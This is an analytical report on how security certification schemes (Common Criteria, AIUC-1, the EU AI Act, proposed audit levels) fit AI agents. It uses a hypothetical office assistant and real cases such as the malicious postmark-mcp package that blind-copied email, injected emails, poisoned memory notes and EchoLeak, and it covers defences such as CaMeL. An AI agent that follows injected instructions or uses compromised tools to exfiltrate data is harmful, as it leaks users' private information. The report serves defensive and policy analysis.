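| Cryptography | The vendor can't prove claims about parts that other companies made |
| Functional testing | Evaluators test less where functions are hard to reach |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
| Guidance | The instructions don't lead to the evaluated configuration, or don't keep the product in it |
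| Drift | The product and its settings change after certification |

Patel argues that vendors could prevent seven of these themselves, for example by comparing the product with the protection profile before they hire a laboratory. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, result from how Common Criteria works.

The taxonomy draws on the standard, on public evaluation documents, on earlier research and on Patel's own work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel left out that laboratory's cases because of client confidentiality, so every named product comes from public sources. Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. The class on guidance relies largely on laboratory experience that readers cannot check, while the class on drift relies on the public record.

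### Guidance that does not lead to the evaluated configuration

To get the product that the laboratory tested, a customer has to follow the vendor's guides to the evaluated configuration. Evaluators are often the first people to try this on a real device. According to Patel, they find missing steps, steps in the wrong order and menus that a firmware update has renamed. Sometimes they have to reset the device and start again. Evaluators can consult the security target and test plan as they work, but an administrator with a short maintenance window probably doesn't have those documents at hand.

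A device can also be configured correctly and then lose the configuration. If the guide leaves out the step that saves a setting permanently, the next restart undoes the change. The device still works, so the administrator has no reason to suspect that the setting is gone.

Many administrators never see the relevant instructions because vendors often put them in a separate Common Criteria supplement, while administrators work from the ordinary manual. Patel blames this partly on the guides' writers, who are often technical writers or consultants working from specifications without a device in front of them. The advice to vendors is to have a newcomer follow the draft on a fresh device, and to add a command that reports whether the device is in its certified state.

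The office assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the laboratory tested it with a setting that requires the employee to approve every outgoing message, and only the supplement mentions that setting. A customer who installs the assistant from the quick-start guide may leave the setting off. The test results would then be accurate for a configuration this customer has never used.

### The choice between a patch and the certified version

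When the vendor releases a security patch, even a customer who has managed to set up the evaluated configuration must either install the patch and run a version that the certificate doesn't cover, or wait and keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers may already know about. Patel points out that certificates are maintained at the pace of the certification scheme, while patches are released at the pace of exploits.

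Most customers should probably install the patch. A known flaw is a definite danger, and much of what the laboratory learned about the old version will still apply to the new one. The choice is harder for a ministry whose purchasing rules require a certified version, because the safer action may break those rules.

Settings also change over time. An administrator may enable an outdated cipher for one old machine or forget to switch off a troubleshooting option. Patel points out that nobody has the job of watching for such changes, and the certificate looks the same afterwards.

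### What assurance continuity does

Common Criteria has procedures for changed products, which it calls assurance continuity. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the Common Criteria rules, describes three of them:

- Maintenance extends the existing certificate to a new version with only minor changes.
- Re-evaluation applies to major changes. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing earlier results that still hold, and the authority issues a new certificate.
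- Re-assessment applies when the product has stayed the same but attacks have improved, as they did with EUCLEAK. The laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis.

For maintenance, the developer writes an impact analysis report, listing the changes and arguing that they don't weaken the assurance. The authority reads it and decides whether the changes are minor. A laboratory normally takes part only if the development environment has changed. In 2025, for example, the American scheme, CCEVS, approved a maintenance report for CertAgent, software for issuing digital certificates, which had moved from patch level 0.3 to 0.4.

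The definition of a minor change lets vendors alter more of a product without a new evaluation when the evaluators examined less of it. A change can count as minor if it doesn't affect the evidence that evaluators used. At EAL1 they don't need the source code, so CCDB gives a change to the source code at that level as an example of a minor change.

Changes outside the boundary are also likely to be classed as minor if the interface stays the same. In the mock security target for the office assistant, the connected tools belonged to the operational environment. A supplier could rewrite a tool's description, which the model reads, and the authority could treat the change as minor or never be told about it.

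Maintenance also "does not consider an evolving attacks landscape", so it can extend a certificate to a new version even if a recent attack breaks both versions. The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for two years after certification. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese edition of the current rules, lets developers apply for maintenance until the certificate expires.

Re-assessment does consider new attacks, but the certificate holder has to request it. Under the Japanese scheme, described in IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, the holder also chooses in advance whether the authority will publish the report. A product that passes with a published report normally gets another five years. If the product fails and the holder chose publication, the certificate stays valid and the authority discloses the lower level of resistance that the product reached. If the holder chose not to publish,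 the authority moves the certificate to its archive. A vendor that expects to fail can avoid both outcomes by not applying.

The EU's scheme, EUCC, is stricter. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, the certification body should withdraw the certificate of a product that fails re-assessment, though it may issue a new one with a different scope. The regulation also lists a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, and major changes require re-evaluation.

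That could leave customers waiting for important patches, but EUCC lets a vendor have its patching procedure assessed along with the product, according to the text of the scheme on EUR-Lex. If someone later confirms a critical vulnerability, the vendor can release the patch immediately, so customers get the fix while the re-evaluation is still under way. The vendor must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days. This is a sensible solution, but it covers only changes that the vendor makes and knows about.

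### What can change in an agent after a test

A router's vendor gives each patch a version number, so the customer can at least see that something has changed. The office assistant can change in ways that its version number doesn't show, and the vendor controls only some of these changes.

| What changes | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor or its model supplier | A new model follows instructions that the old one ignored |
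| System prompt (the developer's instructions) | The vendor | The vendor shortens a warning about outside text |
| Connected tools | The customer, sometimes the vendor | An administrator adds a web browser |
| Tool descriptions and behaviour | The tool's supplier | A new description asks for more data |
| Permissions | The customer | The assistant may now send mail outside the company |
| Memory | Employees, and outsiders whose text the assistant reads | A web page leaves a false note |

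A new model may follow injected instructions more or less often than the old one. A new permission may not change how often the model follows them, but it can turn a harmless failure into a leak. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers static risk assessments insufficient for agents because an agent's behaviour can change with context, available tools and other systems' responses.

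Customers also have less control than the table suggests. An administrator can refuse to connect a tool but, after connecting one, may not learn that the supplier has changed it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, the software that connects agents to tools does not tell users when a tool's definition changes.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, someone uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let an agent send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the attacker had copied Postmark's own public code and released it under the same name.

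The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every outgoing email. These emails could include password reset links.

Koi describes the package as part of developers' daily work by then. The dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) make this less convincing, because the attacker uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Two days is little time to earn much trust, but it is enough for a developer to test a tool, approve it and let later versions install automatically.

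A test of version 1.0.15 would have been accurate, but repeating it on version 1.0.16 might not have caught the change. The tool still delivered each email to the right person, so a tester would have had to check who else received it. Comparing the tool's old and new descriptions would probably have missed the change too, since the attacker had changed the code.

A company could have protected itself by staying on version 1.0.15. This works for software the company runs itself, but many tools run on their supplier's servers. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different results than on the first day, although every server still reported its original version number. These were ordinary changes, not attacks, but an attacker could also change a tool without changing its reported version number.

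### How often tools change

Estimates of how often tools change vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address. In 40.6 percent, the change was silent: the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. These included 370 servers, 4.2 percent of the 8,900, that had moved to a different host under the same name.

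Kraishan's figures don't show that any of these changes were malicious. They also leave out tool definitions, the most important text for an agent, because the registry doesn't record them.

Bharti found a lower figure in a study summarised by *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026): of 19,099 servers followed for 88.6 days, 8.6 percent rewrote their descriptions. Part of the gap arises because Kraishan's 51.1 percent corresponds to only about 21 percent of the whole registry, and covers nearly a year and more kinds of change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at individual tools rather than servers and found that 54.6 percent of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version.

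Even the lowest figure matters to a customer who connects several servers. If each of ten servers has an 8.6 percent chance of rewriting its description in about three months, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.914^10, or about 59 percent. Checking only the servers that have changed often in the past would save work, but it would miss changes on other servers, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026).

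### Three rules for testing again

For AIUC-1, AIUC repeats its technical tests on a fixed schedule, every quarter between annual audits. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, so a new attack could be included in the next round. However, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. An agent could do badly on a quarterly test without the certificate showing it.

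Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change can take on the provider's legal duties. A provider that assesses its own system is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

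The third rule is to recertify when attacks improve, as in Common Criteria re-assessment. But re-assessment keeps the original security target. If that target includes the assumption that retrieved content is trustworthy, the laboratory would not test a new kind of injected email, even if the attack were well known. Re-assessment also depends on the product being unchanged, which is rarely true of an agent.

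### A timeline for the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant passes its AIUC-1 audit, an EU conformity assessment and a Common Criteria evaluation on 10 January 2028. The customer also uses the assistant to rank job applicants, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The Common Criteria security target includes injected mail. AIUC tests the version then on sale, with the vendor's standard tools, on 10 April and 10 July. The table shows which rule would lead to a retest after each event.

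| Date | Event | AIUC-1 quarterly test | AI Act, substantial modification | Re-assessment for new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The vendor replaces the model | Yes, on 10 April | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it | No |
| 14 February | The vendor rewrites the system prompt | Yes, on 10 April | Only if it affects compliance | No |
| 6 March | The customer connects a web browser | Only if AIUC tests the same tool | Possibly | No |
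| 20 March | A supplier rewrites the calendar tool's description | Only if AIUC tests the same tool | Unlikely | No |
| 3 April | A web page leaves a false note in memory | No | Unlikely | No |
| 22 May | Researchers publish a new injection method | On 10 July, if AIUC adds it | No | Yes, if the vendor applies |
| 5 June | The customer allows mail to outside addresses | No | Possibly | No |

The quarterly test works best for the vendor's own changes, but customers use the new model for 69 days before AIUC tests it. The AI Act could require an assessment sooner if the vendor judges the new model to be a substantial modification.

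Re-assessing the certified version against the new injection method of 22 May would give customers little information about the assistant they use. That version has January's model, which the vendor stopped supplying on 1 February. Before a re-assessment could cover the current assistant, the vendor would have to get the new version re-evaluated, and it might replace the model again before the laboratory finished.

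None of the rules reliably covers what the customer and outsiders do. The most dangerous event may be the customer connecting a web browser on 6 March. Until then, the assistant could read private mail and messages from strangers but had no easy way to send data out. The browser provides one, completing Willison's "lethal trifecta". The vendor may not know about the connection, and the administrator who made it may not know that the January tests ran without a browser.

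## Who sets the scope and pays for the evaluation

The vendor of the office assistant could have asked AIUC to test it with a web browser in January, which would have made the certificate more useful to the customer who connected one in March. But the wider test would have cost the vendor more and made the assistant more likely to fail, and few customers would have noticed the wider scope.

According to Murdoch and colleagues, a US Department of Defense task force identified many of these problems in a 1970 report. The task force warned, for example, against mixing certified and uncertified components, which is what later went wrong with the IBM 4758. Anderson and Fuloria argue that certification programmes fail mostly because of bad incentives, for instance when no powerful party is liable for the damage.

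### Why a narrow scope pays

Anderson and Fuloria start from an example by the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale, of which half are reliable and worth $2,000 each and half are bad and worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price, so mostly bad cars stay on the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of security products have a similar problem, because the vendor knows far more about the product's flaws than they do.

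A certificate solves this problem only if it costs a good vendor less than a bad one. Suppose a certificate for an office assistant brings any vendor $100,000 in extra profit. The vendor of a sound assistant spends $60,000 on the evaluation. The vendor of a weak one would have to spend $150,000, because its product would need repairs first. Only the first vendor applies, so customers can rely on the certificate.

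If the scheme lets vendors leave incoming mail out of scope, the weak vendor no longer has to fix how its assistant handles injected instructions, and its cost falls to $70,000. Both vendors then apply, and customers can't tell their products apart. The sound vendor could pay for a wider scope, but it would recover the cost only if customers read security targets and paid more for the product with the wider scope.

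Sometimes the worst sellers are the most eager to be certified. TRUSTe was an industry scheme that endorsed websites as safe for visitors. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the researcher Ben Edelman found in 2006 that certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious, for example by trying to infect visitors with spyware. A dishonest operator could buy the seal for less than it would cost to clean up the site. Buyers can therefore be wrong to treat a certificate as even weak evidence in a product's favour. The comparison doesn't show that certification made any site worse, however, and a website seal is very different from a laboratory evaluation.

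A certificate can also remain profitable after people find flaws in the product. Oracle had several products evaluated under Common Criteria and, after the attacks of September 2001, advertised them as "unbreakable". People soon found vulnerabilities in them, which brought bad publicity. Senior Oracle staff still considered the campaign a huge success because it increased sales.

### Laboratories that compete for vendors

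Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues point out that vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. To guard against this, a government body reads the laboratory's report before granting the certificate, and it can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work.

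Neither Anderson and Fuloria nor Murdoch and colleagues knew of any laboratory that had lost its licence. This is only what a few well-informed researchers knew up to 2012, and an authority might have warned a laboratory in private. Still, laboratories are unlikely to worry much about a penalty that nobody can remember being imposed.

Anderson and Fuloria describe a case that helps explain the authorities' reluctance. In the late 1990s, France proposed digital tachographs, which record the driving hours and speed of lorries. The British and German governments objected that the proposals were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then oppose the proposals only by challenging a laboratory it had licensed, which would have undermined confidence in the whole system. It let the proposals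 go ahead, which made the roads somewhat less safe.

Whoever commissions an evaluation can also choose a laboratory with little relevant expertise, as the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland did. Their security target specified passwords and audit records but left out any detailed treatment of the hard part of the problem, which was how to stop users from inferring private facts about patients from the database's answers. An AI vendor could do the same by hiring a laboratory that is excellent at testing encryption but has never attacked an agent.

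### "Common Criteria evaluated"

The British PIN terminals that researchers tapped with a paperclip were approved without even these safeguards. APACS, the banks' trade association, ran its own approval scheme. A licensed laboratory evaluated the Ingenico terminal against a protection profile produced by the banking industry. To get a proper certificate, the vendor would then have had to file the laboratory's report with GCHQ, the British agency in charge of Common Criteria, which would have published it. Nobody filed the report, and APACS described the terminal as "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified".

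APACS kept both the report and the laboratory's name secret, so GCHQ could not discipline the laboratory and outsiders could not check what it had tested. GCHQ did not know about the terminal and denied responsibility. After Drimer and colleagues reported their attack, APACS refused to withdraw its approval. Few shoppers would have known the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". According to Murdoch and colleagues, some vendors claimed that their terminals were certified anyway.

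The people who depended most on the terminals had no part in choosing them. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks could argue that someone had used the right PIN, so the customer must have been "negligent or complicit". Banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence of security but often didn't disclose the reports, so the customer's experts had nothing to examine. Anderson and Fuloria's general principle is that if one party guards a system and another pays when it fails, the first won't work hard enough. They add that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after chip and PIN arrived, though other causes may have contributed.

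Different parties can hold these roles with an office assistant too. If an injected email makes it leak a supplier's bank details, the loss may fall on the supplier, who has never seen the assistant's certificate. Companies that buy the assistant are in a stronger position than bank customers. Anderson and Fuloria were more hopeful about industrial control systems because the buyers bear much of the damage from an attack and have the expertise and buying power to make demands. Shell, for example, agreed to push for a private certificate called Achilles in its purchasing requirements.

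### Who does what under AIUC-1

AI vendors want AIUC-1 certificates mainly because large customers ask for evidence of security. Lovable was the first coding-agent platform to get one, and *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) described procurement as the certificate's target.

The vendor chooses both the scope and the auditor. Besides Schellman, Sensiba now has provisional accreditation and BSI offers the audit of operational controls. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

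Only AIUC runs the attack test, so vendors can't shop around for the easiest test, as they can under Common Criteria. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, AIUC also writes the standard and issues the certificate. No outside authority supervises AIUC as GCHQ supervises British laboratories.

In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a late 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, said vendors pay the company every year, with prices ranging broadly from five to six figures. Dattani said AIUC had worked closely with its smallest customer, which began with two or three employees, to set up the required security measures and fix the problems the tests had found. This probably made the product safer, but AIUC then had to judge work it had helped with. Schellman, by contrast, says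 it acts only as an assessor, not as a consultant.

Kvist also said there was no neat rule for when to stop testing and that the market would decide based on how much assurance people wanted and would pay for. This works well if customers can recognise a deeper test and make vendors pay for it. Otherwise, vendors will tend to buy the shallowest test that satisfies the customer's procurement department.

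Some of the companies that AIUC certifies also advise it on the standard, much as lock makers helped shape lock standards. But AIUC also consults security officers at companies that buy agents, including JPMorgan Chase. The lock standards might have covered bumping sooner if lock buyers had also been consulted.

### How AIUC earns money from insurance

Accounts of AIUC's insurance business differ. When AIUC launched, Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reported that the company offers liability cover to vendors and their customers, priced according to audit results. Stan writes that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) treats the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification.

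The founders' interview gives the clearest account from AIUC itself. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers carry the risk, while AIUC helps design the policies and assess the AI agents. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so AIUC would receive much less, or nothing, after large losses. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked critical questions but disclosed that he had invested in the company.

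Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, instead reports that AIUC earns commission on premiums, which usually makes up most of such a firm's revenue, and may get a bonus if losses and sales volume meet certain targets. It cites no document for this. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, also describes a commission with a possible bonus for low losses.

The two arrangements reward AIUC differently. Suppose AIUC has to decide whether to certify a weak agent as if it were sound. The insurer relies on AIUC's assessment, so it would charge the same premium for the certified weak agent as for a sound one. The figures in this example are invented, though the certification fee is within the range Kvist confirmed.

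| | Sound agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee paid to AIUC | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance premium | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected claims | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| AIUC's income from a 15% commission on the premium | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| AIUC's income from a 25% share of the profit | $15,000 | −$15,000 |

If AIUC receives only commission, it earns as much from the weak agent as from the sound one. If it receives a share of the profit, the weak agent costs it $15,000, assuming the insurer deducts the loss from AIUC's share of the profit on other policies. AIUC still gains $35,000 by certifying the weak agent, because the certification fee is larger than its share of the loss. Its incentive to be strict therefore depends on whether it shares in profits and on how its insurance income compares with its certification income.

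AIUC's own statements show that it planned to tie its insurance income to the insurers' profit, but not the percentage or whether it also receives commission that doesn't depend on losses. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a "commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance", but the disclosure covers the standard, the tests and the certificate and doesn't mention insurance income. The same document recommends that outside assessors make their conflicts of interest transparent, and publishing the terms of its insurance contracts would be a good way for AIUC to do so.

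### Korman's criticism and AIUC's reply

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and Mindgard both report security researcher Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. A strict standard may deter vendors, a failed test may lose AIUC a customer, and refusing a certificate may also lose it an insurance sale. Both articles compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high.

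Labenz raised the same comparison in the interview. Kvist replied that a rating agency such as Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas the insurance business gives AIUC "skin in the game". Kvist said that if certified agents caused large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Kvist also cited UL, which tests electrical products, as a successful standard that insurers had created.

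The comparison with UL is only partly convincing. Anderson and Fuloria also say that UL began by evaluating products for the insurance industry, whereas vendors pay for AIUC's certification. Even with those origins, UL's standard for high-security locks left out bumping.

AIUC's main argument is stronger. An insurer that expects to pay claims has good reason to want honest tests and the expertise to question them. But this pressure applies only to insured agents and losses that lead to claims. Dattani accepted that some low-risk products may not need insurance. If an assistant leaks acquisition plans and nobody traces the leak, the insurer pays nothing and AIUC's results don't reflect it.

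Rare, large losses are a further problem. After several profitable years, a single injection message could work on many customers' agents at once. AIUC would lose future income and perhaps its business, but the insurers would pay the claims. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers instead of letting them choose their own safety auditors, so that insurers put their own capital behind their risk assessments. AIUC's model has some of this advantage because the insurers' capital is at risk, but the company that runs the tests doesn't pay the claims.

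Four kinds of evidence would help decide whether Korman's concern or AIUC's reply carries more weight:

- **Income:** how much AIUC earns from certification fees, from commission on premiums and from a share of profits.
- **Failures:** how many agents fail, and how often AIUC refuses or withdraws a certificate from a paying customer. Mindgard notes that AIUC has no public procedure for what happens after a failed quarterly test.
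- **Claims:** whether certified agents cause smaller insured losses than similar uncertified agents with the same cover.
- **Outside attacks:** whether certified agents resist attacks better than similar uncertified ones when AIUC neither pays the testers nor chooses the attacks.

The last comparison would be the most useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a loss or making a claim. It would resemble Edelman's study of TRUSTe, but with agents instead of websites. Careful vendors may seek certification first, so researchers would have to allow for certified agents doing better even if certification added nothing. If nearly every applicant passed and certified agents were as easy to break as others, AIUC's share in the insurance results would not be giving it enough reason to be strict.

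A buyer could ask what the vendor's insurer charges to cover the agent and which losses it excludes. If two vendors hold the same certificate but one pays three times as much for the same cover, its insurer probably knows of a risk that the certificate doesn't show.

### Self-assessment and government testing

For most high-risk uses, the EU AI Act lets providers declare their own compliance, so no vendor-paid laboratory is needed. Buyers are less likely to mistake a provider's own declaration for an independent verdict. But the provider has the same reason as any other vendor to choose narrow tests, and authorities can't act until someone discovers that the declaration is wrong. An applicant who loses a job to a rival whose CV contained hidden instructions may never suspect anything.

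When buyers do bear the risk, they may refuse to buy, as happened under an earlier EU law, the Electronic Signature Directive. Smartcard vendors lobbied hard over the directive, and the protection profiles for signing devices ended up aimed at smartcards. A smartcard has no trustworthy display, so malware on a PC could get it to sign the wrong transaction. The directive also presumed that signatures made with certified devices were valid. According to Anderson and Fuloria, anyone who bought such a device therefore accepted unlimited liability for whatever it appeared to have signed, and businesses and consumers declined to buy. Bank customers had no comparable way to refuse the PIN terminals.

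Government testing takes the choice of laboratory away from the vendor. The 1970 task force recommended that testers act for the head of the department responsible for running the system, so the organisation that set the scope would also have suffered from a bad evaluation. Under the Orange Book, NSA engineers did the testing, and a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process. Evaluation often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Common Criteria moved much of the work to commercial laboratories, partly to get more products evaluated at lower cost. Orange Book evaluation would probably be too slow for an agent whose model changes every few months.

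If CAISI certified AI agents for the US government, vendors could no longer pick a lenient laboratory. The scope could still be wrong, as it was when the NSA itself rated Windows NT on computers with disabled floppy drives.

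## Proposals for certifying the whole agent

Windows NT was tested without working floppy drives, and changing who paid for the evaluation would not have fixed that. Researchers have therefore also proposed changing what an evaluation covers, what a certificate contains and when it expires. The oldest of these proposals dates from 1970.

### Three certifications instead of one

The 1970 task force's report is usually called the Ware Report, after its chairman, Willis Ware. It divided certification into three kinds:

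- **Design certification** establishes that the safeguards built into a system work as intended and are together good enough for classified information.
- **Installation certification** establishes that those safeguards are present on the equipment actually in use, and that the staff's procedures support them.
- **Recertification** repeats some of the tests periodically, after a malfunction, and after changes that might affect security.

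Murdoch and colleagues say that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 provide only design certification. They also propose recertifying payment terminals whenever criminals become more capable. Terminal certificates do expire, but usually after the manufacturer has stopped selling the product.

An installation check would probably have caught the Windows NT problem, because an examiner would have found working floppy drives on machines whose rating assumed the drives were disabled. It would have helped less with the IBM 4758. An examiner would have noticed that the certificate didn't cover the banking software, but someone would still have had to attack that software to find the flaw in how it handled key halves.

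For the office assistant, the vendor could pay once for the design certification. Each customer would then have its installation checked, including the connected tools, the permissions and the setting that makes employees approve outgoing messages. Connecting a web browser would trigger recertification. The task force let the organisation's security officer judge how much retesting a change needed. That officer has more reason to be careful than a vendor, since the organisation's own secrets are at risk. But a thousand customers cannot each hire a laboratory, so software would have to do most of the checking.

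### A certified state that software can check

Patel thinks the most valuable thing a vendor could add is a command that reports whether a product is in its certified configuration. Cryptographic modules have had similar indicators for years, and some vendors already supply tools that make this check. Patel would also like certification schemes to publish the certified configuration in a machine-readable file. The same file could record which functions the evaluators tested thoroughly and how far they searched for vulnerabilities. At present, the certificate shows only whether the product is certified.

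An agent's file could list fingerprints of the model, the system prompt, the harness and every tool description. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes when the contents do. If the file also listed the approved tools and permissions, a daily comparison would catch five of the seven events in the earlier timeline, all except the false note in memory and the newly published attack. It would also miss a supplier who changes how a tool behaves on its own servers without changing the description.

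The comparison has to run in ordinary software, because if an employee asks the assistant whether it is still certified, an injected email could determine the answer. Customers would also have to trust the vendor about which model runs on its servers.

A check that requires an exact match would soon show a permanent warning, which administrators would learn to ignore. Patel advises vendors to specify which kinds of update preserve the certified configuration. Vendors can manage this for a router, but nobody can yet predict which model updates will leave resistance to injection unchanged.

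### A security document short enough to read

A list of approved parts doesn't show whether they are safe together. For complex systems such as chip-card payments, Drimer and colleagues proposed a security architecture document that every designer would read. It would be public if the public had to rely on the system, and at most a few pages long, because designers who also have to worry about cost and reliability won't follow a complicated set of rules. For each protective boundary, such as a terminal's case, it would specify:

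- what the designers assume about attackers and about any outer layers of protection
- which data crosses the boundary, and what protection that data needs
- what the boundary guarantees to the parts inside it
- how it protects any further sealed parts that it encloses.

Drimer and colleagues tried the method on British card payments. They listed three things to protect (the card's details, the PIN and the amount on the screen) and followed each across the boundaries. Doing this on paper is enough to reveal the unprotected link between terminal and card, and it requires no knowledge of tamper sensors.

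Applied to EchoLeak, the same exercise would have traced a confidential message from the mailbox to the model, into the answer, through the browser and on to an approved site. For that last step, someone would have had to record what approved sites do with the requests they receive, and an accurate entry for the Teams service would have exposed the leak.

The document would also have to cover every combination of options that affects the protected data. For an agent with ten optional tools, that means 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Drimer and colleagues hoped having to list these combinations would discourage designers from adding more options, but customers choose an agent partly for the tools they can connect. A practical shortcut would be to record which parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" each tool supplies, so an administrator can see when a new tool completes the trifecta.

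### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company that develops an advanced model, including its internal systems and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which people draw conclusions about the whole after examining only one part. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far a reader can rely on an audit.

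| Level | Duration | What auditors receive and do | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system, switch its filters on and off, run their own tests, interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | See some internal data and logs, repeat some of the company's tests, attack the system extensively, check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
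| AAL-3, high | Several years | Have full access to all models and the right to examine any decision; monitor continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Add hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

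In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They expected the top two levels to become feasible in 2027 at the earliest. They described the cost estimates as very uncertain.

The proposal addresses several of the older failures. Auditors would test for the possibility that the company is deceiving them. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, which removes the auditors' usual reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until the auditors had reviewed the change. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

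The levels are less useful to someone buying an office assistant. The model's developer could pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone examining the calendar tool the buyer connected. A higher level means that the auditors saw more and took less on trust, not that the product resists stronger attackers. Buyers could easily misunderstand "AAL-3" in this way, as they do "EAL4". Two of the paper's many co-authors, including Rajiv Dattani, work for AIUC, which could gain from a larger market for assurance.

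### Certifying limits instead of resistance

Under all these proposals, an evaluator still measures how often a model follows a stranger's instructions, and that rate can change with the next model or attack. Some researchers would rather certify limits that hold even when the model is fooled. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what the agent can do.

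Permissions must be checked outside the model, but checking only the employee's permissions is not enough. The harness in the mock security target did this, and the attack still succeeded. A better check also considers what the employee asked for and where the data came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this. It also tracks who may read each piece of data, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send a summary of the morning's mail to a colleague, Julie:

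1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the messages under a name that the planning model can use without seeing their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
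4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a policy, such as a rule that text from private mail may go only to people cleared to read it.
5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the summary.

A stranger can send an email telling the second model to forward the acquisition messages, but that model can't call tools, and the program has no step for forwarding them. A laboratory could inspect the interpreter, confirm that no mail reaches the planning model and try to make forbidden tool calls. Its findings about these limits would still hold if the vendor replaced either model.

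### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured a larger loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They tested five language models on 112 professional tasks, using systems in which one agent delegates work to four others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model must write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it.

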